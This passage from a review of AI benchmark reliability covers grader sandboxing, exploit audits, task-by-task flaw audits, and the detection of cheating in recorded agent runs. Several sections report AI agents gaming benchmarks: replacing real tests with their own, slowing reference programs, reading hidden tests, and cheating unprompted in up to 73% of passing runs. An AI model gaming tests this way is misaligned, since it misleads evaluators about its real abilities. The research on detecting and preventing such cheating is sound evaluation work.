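Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, measured the effect of separation more directly. They moved the grading of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks into a separate sandbox and told Claude Opus 5 to cheat. When the model had descriptions of publicly known exploits, separation cut its success rate at cheating from 95% to 18%. When it could read the grader's code, the rate fell only from 99% to 96%. In one task, the sandbox received the agent's whole project folder, so the agent's own tests could replace the real ones. Repeated attacks and repairs lowered these cheating rates further, to 5% and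 63%, while Opus 5's success rate on honest attempts stayed above 90%.

Separating the grader from the agent's environment is easier when a benchmark is first built. Harbor (2026), a framework that runs FrontierSWE and SkillsBench, now lets builders grade in a separate sandbox and choose which files to copy into it. The grader can access only those files, so this doesn't suit a task whose result depends on the rest of the agent's environment.

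Repairs can also make a grader reject honest work. One OSWorld repair gives zero on any task whose expected result comes from the agent's own virtual machine, to stop agents from tampering with both sides of the comparison, so honest agents fail those tasks too. Wang and colleagues don't report whether honest agents could still pass the repaired benchmarks, so part of the improvement may have come from repairs that also fail honest agents.

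Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, guard against repairs that block legitimate solutions by having a third agent solve each repaired task honestly before they accept the repair. To save time on KernelBench, they instead checked repairs against a single reference solution. Some of those repairs blocked a legitimate way to write graphics-processor programs, which went unnoticed because the reference solution didn't use it.

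### Exploitable does not mean exploited

As with SWE-Lancer, a successful attack shows that a benchmark can be exploited, not that any reported score came from an exploit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether models use these exploits in normal runs, and that some may be hard for a model to devise.

BenchJack also had an advantage over most agents under test, because it could read the grader's code. Zhong and colleagues gave three leading models only the task descriptions and told them to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks. The models succeeded on 323 of them, or 16%. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, they succeeded on 13 of 89 tasks. Zeng and colleagues later reported 47 of 89, but both papers give the same total of 3,632 successful attacks, so the difference may come from how they counted tasks that appear in more than one benchmark. It isn't good evidence that newer models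 cheat better. Both Terminal-Bench figures are well below BenchJack's 100%.

Those models were instructed to cheat. Without such instructions, models vary widely in how often they cheat. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined passing runs on SWE-bench Pro, where BenchJack had passed every task. The share of passed tasks with confirmed cheating ranged from 0% for GPT-6 Astra to 73% for Anthropic's Fable 5, though the models ran under different conditions. Scores on the same exploitable benchmark can therefore be fair for one model and badly inflated for another.

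Agents may also cheat differently from the auditor. BenchJack beat Terminal-Bench by tampering with the software that runs the tests, but according to Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, the most common loophole in practice is finding solutions on the internet. The maintainers plan to have a judge model review every passing run in a submission. Ordinary logs may not be enough for this review, because *BenchShield* (2026) found that it is almost never possible to tell from them whether an attempted exploit affected the score. Determining that takes extra monitoring during the run.

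A failed attack is weak evidence that a benchmark can't be passed without doing its tasks. On one KernelBench task, Zhong and colleagues found an exploit that slowed down the reference program to make the agent's program look faster. Attackers who could read the grader's code used this exploit twice, but none of 49 attempts without the code found it. Those 49 failures suggest that an attacker without the code would succeed less than about 6% of the time, but one with more information or skill could succeed more often.

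A repair that blocks a known exploit can leave another route to the same information. Luo and colleagues describe a SWE-bench Pro task in which a repair blocked access to an answer in the project's history but left a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere. The original exploit then failed, but one of seven new attempts read the copy. The zero rates for WebArena and OSWorld therefore mean only that BenchJack found no further exploit with the coding agent and effort it had.

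BenchJack also looks only for errors that let an attacker raise its score. A benchmark that resists every attack could still have a grader that rejects correct work, tasks that no one can solve, or wrong reference answers.

All ten benchmarks come from computing, and most use automatic tests or scripts for grading. Only WebArena uses a judge model, and BenchJack's program supplied the judge's verdicts itself instead of trying to manipulate the judge. The study therefore offers little evidence on how easily an agent could manipulate a judge model. This limitation matters more for medical or legal benchmarks that use a model to mark written answers.

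## What do task-by-task audits find?

BenchJack can show that a grader gives credit for work that wasn't done, but it can't show that a grader rejects correct work or that a task is impossible. To find those faults, a reviewer has to check each task by comparing its instructions, reference solution, tests and, ideally, some real attempts. Humans used to do all of this, but AI agents now do much of it.

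### Audits by people

Several teams have examined SWE-bench Verified this way. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a problem that developers fixed in an open-source Python project. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. It writes a patch, or code change, and the grader runs tests that the developers wrote for their own fix. To assemble the set in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, then selected 500 that seemed sound.

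In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong patches that had passed. They had GPT-4o write extra tests, then ran these on the developers' fix and on the agents' passing patches. If the two behaved differently, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests had missed something. The original tests had done so for 26 tasks, and 92 of the 584 patches that had passed those tasks were wrong. The researchers also repaired the program that reads test results from the log, because it sometimes mistook a comment for the name of a test. Its errors affected the records of 271 tasks and had let through 79 wrong patches. Allowing for overlap, the extra tests and the repair exposed 169 wrong patches.

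The corrections changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents on the leaderboard (24%). Amazon's agent had led with 55.0%, followed by devlo with 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost seven patches and devlo lost three, which left them tied at 53.6%. On average, each agent lost fewer than four patches, or less than one percentage point. These small corrections changed so many ranks because the agents' scores were close together.

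OpenAI looked for the opposite error. By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

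OpenAI says the flawed tests reject correct solutions, though secondary accounts disagree on whether they mainly do this or accept wrong ones. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were "narrow", meaning that they required a particular way of writing the solution. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't in the description, so a working patch that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were "wide", OpenAI's term for tests that check features missing from the description. For example, the developers of a mathematics library had fixed three problems at once, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. The word "wide" could suggest a lenient test, which may explain the disagreement among secondary accounts. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other flaws.

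The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 difficult tasks, so it represents 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. OpenAI did not review the other 362 tasks, which o3 solved reliably, and tasks with lenient tests are more likely to be in that group. Yu and colleagues examined only patches that had passed. The two audits don't contradict each other, because each was designed to find a different kind of error.

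OpenAI also found contamination, which raises scores and can offset the effect of a narrow test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly request, and the model's reasoning referred to the release notes that introduced it. Such flawed tasks reward exposure to the benchmark, because a model that saw the original fix in training can supply the unstated name and pass where an equally skilled model would fail. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, urged other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

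Later that year, OpenAI also audited the replacement. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspect. AI agents then investigated each suspect task in its code repository, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a parallel review, five engineers examined each suspect task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

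This audit found that some tasks pass incorrect solutions and others fail correct ones. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the main problem engineers chose most often was low test coverage, which lets incomplete fixes pass. For the agents, the figure was 4.1%. Most of the other broken tasks had overly strict tests, or prompts that omitted or misstated what the tests required.

Models can still pass some of the "broken" tasks. If no model could pass the roughly 180 tasks whose main flaw was something other than low coverage, the highest possible score would be about 75%, yet the best model had reached 80.3%. Some models may have guessed the unstated requirements or remembered the original fix. Others may have cheated, as Luo and colleagues found in many passing runs on this benchmark.

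### How automated audits work

Most benchmark builders can't afford six engineers per task. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents Auto Benchmark Audit, a system that gives most of the work to AI agents. The system has two stages because benchmarks store their tasks in very different ways. One may keep each task in a folder of programs, while another is a single file of questions and answers.

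In the first stage, an evidence-collecting agent downloads the benchmark and works out what counts as a task. It then writes a program that produces a standard record for each task, containing the instructions, the reference answer, and the locations of the tests, the environment files and any recorded runs. The agent also writes notes on how the grader works.

In the second stage, an auditor agent opens those files and looks for mismatches between the instructions and the grader's requirements. It starts afresh on each task, so its verdict on one can't influence the next. For each flaw, it reports the type, the severity, the files that support the finding, the likely effect on scores and a suggested repair. The published audit used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as the auditor, at an average cost of about 60 cents per task.

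Auto Benchmark Audit sorts flaws into three types:

- **Instruction:** the prompt is unclear, misleading or incomplete. A Terminal-Bench 2 task asks the agent to let outside programs send keystrokes to a virtual machine. The test works only if the connection is at one particular file path, which the prompt doesn't give.
- **Environment:** the files, software or outside services don't match what the task needs. Another Terminal-Bench 2 task depended on a live YouTube video.
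- **Evaluation:** the grader is too strict, too lenient or simply wrong. A question in MMMU-Pro, a test of image understanding, shows an Annunciation by Fra Angelico and asks what kind of building he made it for. The reference answer is a royal palace, but he painted it for a convent.

To judge severity, the auditor imagines giving only the prompt to five experienced developers in the relevant field. If most could reliably write a solution that passes, the task scores 0, even if it is very hard. A score of 1 means a minor flaw, where a competent person could find the missing information with some effort, for instance in a project's history. A score of 2 means a major flaw, where expertise can't make up for the missing information, or the tests check something other than what the prompt asks for.

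This question exposes strict graders better than lenient ones, because all five developers will pass a test that accepts almost anything. The auditor also had separate instructions to look for lenient tests, and it found some. One task in Toolathlon, a test of tool use, requires three researchers' names, but the grader checks only two.

The auditor can work from the task files alone (static mode) or also read recorded runs and their test results. On eight benchmarks audited both ways, the share of tasks it marked as having major flaws was 8.5 percentage points higher when it could read the runs. Of the tasks it marked as major with the runs, it also marked about 53% as major in static mode. Reading the runs reveals problems that appear only during execution, such as an outside service that has changed. Static mode was better for spotting other flaws, including tests that the agent under evaluation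 could read.

BenchGuard, described in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), explores less and costs less. It puts a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment settings into one request to a language model. It asks the model to go through these parts in order, then merge any findings that a single repair would resolve. Running five models on 50 bioinformatics tasks cost $14.38, or about six cents per task for each model.

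The method is suited to finding contradictions between parts of a task that look fine separately. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, one instruction names a file of heart recordings sampled at 1,000 hertz, but the reference solution reads a different file sampled at 100 hertz. Another instruction asks for a list of chemical formulas in a standard notation, but the grading script searches for drug names. Both tasks had been through several rounds of expert review. Tu and colleagues suggest that builders overlook such errors because they know their own solution too well to notice what they have left out. The benchmark's developers confirmed these two flaws and ten others.

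BenchGuard covers only tasks with a defined output and a repeatable way to check it. It excludes open-ended conversation and actions with irreversible effects, such as making a purchase. Its reports list possible problems for experts to check.

Component-based benchmark auditing (COBA) also looks for mismatches between the parts of a task: the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring rules. It combines fixed rules with a language model's review, according to *AgentSuite* (Suh, Ji and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML). The expected actions matter for customer-service and similar benchmarks, where an agent must take the right steps with its tools and there may be no reference program to run.

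Reading a task may not be enough to find its defects if its environment changes after release. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of 28 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks in which a third agent, the verifier, runs the reference solution, challenges the auditor's conclusion and checks that the proposed repair fixes the underlying defect. The researchers added the verifier because auditing alone had not reliably caught environment changes in trial runs.

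### Flaw rates by domain

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues applied static mode to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. They took the benchmarks from the test results that AI companies published with five recent models and from papers accepted at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. The last column counts tasks whose worst flaw was minor.

| Domain | Benchmarks | Tasks audited | Major flaw | Minor flaw only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
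| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| Medical | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Multimodal (mainly images) | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Retrieval and search | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
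| All | 168 | 34,285 | 25.7% | 15.1% |

Medical tasks had major flaws about three times as often as coding or mathematics tasks, so the quality of well-known coding benchmarks may not carry over to medicine. However, rates varied widely within domains. The auditor found major flaws in 785 of 900 tasks in three medical benchmarks, MedChain, ClinBench and CGBench, but in only 17 of 500 tasks in EndoBench. Without the first three, the medical rate would be about 28%.

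The professional group has only eight benchmarks, including some on finance but none devoted to law. The auditor found major flaws in 7 of 50 tasks in Finance Agent, close to the average for coding benchmarks, and in 144 of 200 tasks in a benchmark on oil and gas. Buyers should therefore check the audit result for the specific benchmark rather than rely on the figure for its field.

The most common type of flaw depends largely on how a benchmark grades its answers. Instruction flaws made up 65% of the flaws in mathematics and 69% in science, where the grader usually compares a number or a multiple-choice option with the reference. Evaluation flaws were the largest group in retrieval (57%) and safety (51%), where answers often have several parts and are graded by a judge model or against a rubric. Environment flaws were almost absent from mathematics and science, but more common in multimodal,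 professional and agent tasks.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues attribute the differences between domains to complex environments and grading. Grading seems the better explanation, since coding tasks often need complex environments and still have the second-lowest rate of major flaws. Repeated repair may also have helped the coding benchmarks, some of which have had years of scrutiny. A coding agent guided by questions about "competent developers" may also judge programming tasks more accurately than clinical ones. The team had people check samples of the findings from 12 benchmarks, none of which covered medicine or safety.

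The rates also depend on where the auditor draws the line between major and minor flaws. In SWE-bench Pro, the automated audit's static mode found major flaws in 11.6% of tasks and only minor ones in another 19.4%. The total of 31% is close to the 34% that OpenAI's engineers considered broken, although the two audits may not have flagged the same tasks. Comparing only the 11.6% with OpenAI's 34% would suggest that the automated audit missed most of the problems.

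Wang, Bianchi and colleagues also excluded benchmarks with inherently subjective grading, because their auditor needs something definite, such as a test suite or an answer key, to compare with the instructions. The medical rate therefore provides little evidence about an important part of high-stakes work, such as advising a patient when clinicians disagree about what good advice is.

### Are the scores too low?

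Wang, Bianchi and colleagues used the audits that included recorded runs to test how flawed tasks affect scores. They removed every task in which the auditor had found a major or minor flaw and recalculated the published results. Average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The top three agents on SWE-bench Verified kept their places, but one lower-ranked agent rose eight places and another fell eight.

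The obvious reading is that flawed tasks had been holding the scores down. This fits OpenAI's finding that many tests reject correct patches. But removing any group of tasks that systems often fail will raise their scores, whether those tasks are unfair or just hard. Let p be a system's original success rate, f the share of tasks removed and q its success rate on those tasks. The score then rises by

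f(p − q) / (1 − f)

Suppose a system passes 75 of 100 tasks and the auditor removes 20, including 7 that the system passed. Its score rises from 75% to 85% (68 of 80), whether or not the removed tasks were flawed.

Removing the flagged tasks raised the leading agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 79.2% to 90.8%. The spacing between the recalculated scores implies that about 400 of the 500 tasks remained. If so, the agent had passed about a third of the removed tasks, compared with 91% of the rest. Unfair tests could explain the gap, but so could an auditor that tends to wrongly flag hard tasks as flawed.

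The auditor had also seen which attempts failed. Someone who knows that an agent failed will look harder for a flaw in the task to excuse it, and a language model may do the same. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues tested the simplest version of this objection by checking how the agents had done on the tasks with major flaws. If the auditor were just relabeling failures, nearly all of the additional flaws it found by reading runs would be in tasks that the agent had failed. On most of the benchmarks, a fair number were in tasks that the agent had passed, sometimes more than in static mode.

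This result shows that the flags don't only track failure, but they may still be biased toward failed tasks, and even a moderate bias would account for part of the rise. One way to measure that part would be to recalculate the scores using only the flaws found in static mode, where the auditor doesn't know which models failed. Some bias could remain, because the auditing model may flag a task as unclear for the same reason that other models fail it.

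Removing only the tasks with major flaws raises the average score of the top 15 agents on SWE-bench Verified by about 5 points instead of 12. This more cautious estimate is also easier to defend. The auditor defines a minor flaw as one that a competent developer could resolve with some effort, and working out what a vague bug report means is part of a programmer's job. An agent that fails a task with a minor flaw may well lack a skill the benchmark ought to measure.

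Repairing the tasks and rerunning the same agents would give a clearer answer than removing the tasks, because the difficult work would stay in the benchmark. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 have proposed changes to 22 of its tasks, such as stating a requirement that the tests already enforced or storing a YouTube video with the task that uses it. If scores on those tasks rise after the repairs, and the tests still reject wrong solutions, the old scores were too low.

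The evidence on whether flawed tasks raise or lower scores is narrow, because Wang, Bianchi and colleagues recalculated scores for only five benchmarks, four on coding and one on data analysis. A flawed coding test usually requires a detail that the prompt left out, which lowers scores. In a medical benchmark, an error in the answer key can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, or an answer that repeats the error to be marked right, so a high flaw rate alone doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low.

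## What do answers and recorded runs reveal?

An auditor who reads only a benchmark's files has to infer how AI systems earn their scores. The systems' results are more direct evidence. The auditor can withhold part of a question and see whether the score drops, compare many systems' answers to find questions with odd patterns, or read the logs of individual runs, as auditors did in some of the task-by-task audits.

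### Withholding or changing the input

If a system scores equally well without a piece of information, its score doesn't depend on that information. In 2023 two teams applied this test to nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives that researchers use to compare self-driving systems. A planner receives camera images and data on the car's motion, then predicts the car's path over the next three seconds. The usual measures were the distance between the predicted path and the human driver's, and how often the predicted path would have hit an obstacle.

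Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, built a simple planner without cameras or laser sensors and reported an average error about 20% lower than that of planners with them. Its inputs included the car's past path, which a human had driven and which might have given away part of the answer. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, therefore removed the past path and kept only the car's speed, acceleration, heading and driving command. Their planner was off by 0.35 meters on average, compared with 0.46 for UniAD and 0.37 for VAD, two leading systems that used cameras as well as motion data. When the team blanked VAD's cameras, VAD could no longer detect anything around the car but planned almost as well as before.

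The planner did so well because 73.9% of the nuScenes data consists of driving straight ahead, where keeping the same speed and direction is usually right. The measures also did not account for whether the path stayed on the road. Li and colleagues added a measure of how often the path crosses the road's edge. The rate was 2.9% for the motion-only planner, 2.5% for VAD and 1.6% for UniAD. This separates the planners better, but the recorded drives are still mostly straight. The main alternative is a simulator in which other cars react to the planner's choices, though Li and colleagues note that simulated traffic and sensor data still differ from real traffic and sensor data.

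In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried a similar test in medicine. They gave six models multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and JAMA. Each question pairs a short case description with one or more images, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash. They then repeated the test without the images. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the five strongest models.

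| Model | NEJM with images | NEJM without | JAMA with images | JAMA without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |

A model that scores almost as well without the images isn't necessarily cheating or guessing, because the case description may contain enough to make the diagnosis. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks for the study considered most JAMA questions solvable from the text. These questions may still be a fair test of diagnosis, but a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can read medical images.

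For a stricter test, Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed no one could answer without the image. The text was often little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Random guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, so it kept about 38% of its advantage over guessing (17.7 of 46.3 points). GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the images because it usually declined to answer, which the benchmark counts as a failure even though it is the better response in a clinic.

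The team then changed the answer options to find out where the extra points came from. When they replaced all four wrong options with ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%, which is chance level. The correct answer was still on the list, so the model had apparently relied on clues from the original set of options. It may have seen that set in training, or the options may have hinted at the answer. With the images, the same change raised its score to 90.9%, presumably because irrelevant options are easy to rule out.

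Other results from the study are harder to interpret. Shuffling the answer options lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points without images and raised it by 4.6 points with them. With only 175 questions, either change could be due to chance. Gu and colleagues treat the fall as a sign of shortcuts but suggest the rise may be noise. For 40 other questions, they replaced the image with one that made a previously wrong option correct, and GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They attribute the drop to memorized links between images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. A model that ignored the new images would have scored far below 51.7%.

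Altering the answer options can also test models on questions without images. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct option in 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical board exams, with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. All six models did worse on the altered versions of these 68 questions. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell the least, from 92.6% to 83.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell the most, from 80.9% to 42.6%.

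Someone taking the original exam only has to recognize the best option, whereas the altered version requires rejecting every other option with enough confidence to choose none of them. A model that reasons could therefore score lower on the altered version, although Bedi and colleagues argue that it should score the same because the clinical reasoning is the same in both. Physicians might lose points too, but the study didn't test any. The differences between models are better evidence because the change was the same for every model. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the same original score as DeepSeek-R1 but lost more than 30 points, so two models with equal benchmark scores differed greatly in how well they handled an unfamiliar format.

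These tests don't require running any code, so they suit written questions in medicine or law. For example, an auditor could ask a question about a contract without supplying the contract. An expert must still confirm that the withheld information was necessary or that the altered question still has one right answer, and nearly a third of Bedi and colleagues' questions failed that check. The tests also reveal little about whether the reference answers are correct. A model's score can fall as expected when an auditor removes an image, even if some of the answers in the key are wrong.

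### Comparing answers across systems

Faulty reference answers can leave a pattern in the results of many systems. Suppose that five systems answer five questions, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

| System | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
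| Correlation with total | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.78 | −0.72 | |

Q4 is hard, but the strongest system passes it, as one would expect. Q5 is suspicious because the two strongest systems fail it and the weakest passes. The reference answer may be wrong. If so, strong systems lose the point for answering correctly, while a weak system may pass by making the same mistake as the answer key.

Exam designers have long used such statistics, and Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, applied them to AI benchmarks. They start from the common practice of summarizing a system by its average score. If that average captures everything the benchmark can reveal about the system's ability, then the probability that a system with ability θ passes a question of difficulty z must have the form

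P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

The Rasch model from educational testing assumes that a more able system has a better chance on every question. Systems that pass one question should therefore be more likely to pass any other, so no two questions should be negatively correlated across systems. Truong and colleagues calculate each question's average correlation with the others and send the questions with the lowest averages to an expert.

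One study used model answers from HELM, a public leaderboard, to find suspicious questions in nine benchmarks, with 40 to 91 models per benchmark. Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each. On the benchmark where the method worked best, they confirmed flaws in 42 of the 50, or 84%. Three of the nine benchmarks were medical: MedQA and two medical sections of MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed these and found questions that referred to a missing photograph, asked for rankings that vary by place and year, or had plainly wrong reference answers, such as that blood lactate falls during intense exercise, when it rises.

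One prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, shows how a weakness can help a model pass. The prompt uses heavy slang to request a story about a scheming "bird", meaning a woman from South Asia, who runs a technology company. It is meant to test whether a model will write an ethnic stereotype. Models that didn't understand the slang wrote about actual birds and did better.

The 84% precision is the highest of nine results, and how much it means depends on how many questions were faulty to begin with. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, reviewers found about 30 of the first 100 questions invalid. Nearly all of these were grading faults on HELM, such as rejecting "$7.00" when the reference answer was "$7". Choosing questions at random would therefore have found a fault about 30% of the time. Precision also does not measure how many flaws the method missed. In a test on GSM8K questions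 that earlier reviewers had marked as invalid, each statistic found many of them quickly and the rest more slowly, and none found them all.

Truong and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model review the first 100 GSM8K questions, and reported 98% precision. But with about 30 invalid questions in the set, a single false alarm would lower precision to 97%, so the 98% is more likely the share of all 100 verdicts that were correct.

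Correcting such faults can greatly change how the strongest systems rank. In one comparison of models on GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after other researchers removed or corrected the invalid questions.

The method needs only a record of which system passed which question, without access to the models or rerunning of tasks. It can therefore work in fields where no program can check the answer. None of the nine benchmarks was devoted to law, but someone could extend the review to it, since Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* data release includes results for LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks. It is harder to get results from enough systems. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, which is feasible for exam questions on a public leaderboard but expensive for agent tasks that take hours. The published version also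 needs pass-or-fail marks, so it can't yet handle partial credit, such as a medical answer that earns seven points out of ten.

The statistics can't expose a flawed question that every system passes or every system fails, because its results don't correlate with anything. They also miss shortcuts that strong systems exploit better than weak ones, because strong systems would also score higher on a sound question. A sound question may look suspicious if it tests a skill that otherwise strong systems lack. This could happen with an unusual question about local law in a benchmark that mostly covers general legal principles. The statistics can therefore help an expert choose which questions to review, but they can't establish that a question is wrong.

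### Reading recorded runs

A recorded run is the log of everything an agent did on a task. It can show that the agent passed by cheating, but the evaluator still has to decide how to score that pass. Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 tasks honestly, passes 30 by cheating and fails 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator excludes the runs with cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

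METR (2026) encountered this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended heavily on how it treated those runs:

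| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could have. Excluding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Instead, it used other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and the general trend in AI progress to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

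Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the 11.3-hour figure puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. That comparison is reasonable for a buyer who wants to know how often the model does the work as instructed. It is less suitable for a safety assessment, where underestimating what the model can do may be the more dangerous error.

Recorded runs can also show whether agents used a shortcut. The files of IQuest-Coder's misconfigured SWE-bench environment show that it contained the fixes, but only the logs can show which runs looked them up. It is easier to remove the shortcut, as in the setup described on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which deletes all project history after the date of the original bug report and blocks network access. Rerunning the model in a clean environment produces a usable score rather than the list of suspect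 passes that comes from searching old logs.

Reading logs by hand is slow, so evaluators increasingly have AI models do it. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested how well models detect reward hacking in TRACE, a set of 517 recorded coding sessions, 268 with reward hacking and 249 without. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the sessions, and three software engineers checked them. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged each session alone and 63% when it could compare several.

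These figures are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over the hacked and honest sessions. They are not the share of hacks that the detector caught, although the paper sometimes describes them that way. On TRACE's mix of sessions, a detector that caught one hack in eight and raised no false alarms would score about 45%, while one that guessed by coin toss would score about 50%. A score of 45% is therefore poor, but readers can't work out from it how many hacks the detector missed.

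False alarms matter more in real evaluations, where cheating is often rarer than in TRACE. Deshpande and colleagues combined the verdicts of three leading models, and all three still wrongly flagged 3.5% of the honest sessions. At that rate, a search of 500 runs would produce about 17 false alarms. CAISI found five cases of cheating when it searched about that many runs by o4-mini. A person would still need to review every flag.

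TRACE's sessions are synthetic, and the prompts asked for subtle hacks, so detectors may do better on ordinary logs. However, the results give little reason to expect better performance outside coding. After flagging a session, the models were good at identifying mechanical hacks, such as changes to the tests, but much worse at identifying hacks that depended on intent or context. In medicine and law, deciding whether an agent took a shortcut will often require judging intent or context.

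Evaluators can read old logs without running the tasks again, so this method could work for an agent that handles patient records or drafts contracts. They need complete logs, and they can't catch a wrong reference answer unless they know the subject. The method is much less useful for exam questions, where the only record may be the model's explanation of its answer. Gu and colleagues found models that gave correct answers while describing features of images they had never received. A log of actions is better evidence because it would show which test results an agent opened before recommending a treatment, although a clinician would have to judge whether the agent should have opened others.

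## What if the answer key is disputed or wrong?

Graders can test a program by running it, but they usually have to compare a diagnosis or a legal opinion with a reference answer. This comparison can go wrong if the answer key contains a mistake, if qualified experts disagree about the answer, or if the answer depends on a date, place or fact that the question leaves out.

An expert can correct a plain mistake in the answer key, but changing a disputed answer only replaces one expert's opinion with another's. If a question omits a necessary fact, someone has to rewrite the question. In MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculation, these cases can be hard to tell apart even though the formulas are explicit.

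### How MedCalc-Bench got its answers

Physicians use standard formulas to turn a patient's details into a number that guides treatment. The LACE score, for example, estimates the risk that a patient will die or return to the hospital soon after discharge. One patient might get 4 points for a four-day stay, 3 for an emergency admission, 2 for other illnesses and 2 for two recent emergency visits, for a total of 11.

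*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models can do 55 calculations of this kind from a written patient note. Its notes come from published case reports. GPT-3.5 matched each note to a suitable calculation, GPT-4 extracted the values, and a script for each formula computed the reference answer. The researchers reviewed the 1,047 test cases by hand. The grader accepts a number within 5% of the reference answer.

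### Rechecking the answers

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) rechecked the test answers in three stages. First, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed each answer five times, using web search and a record of how the original team had derived it. In 279 cases (26.6%), at least four of the five reviews found a clinically significant error.

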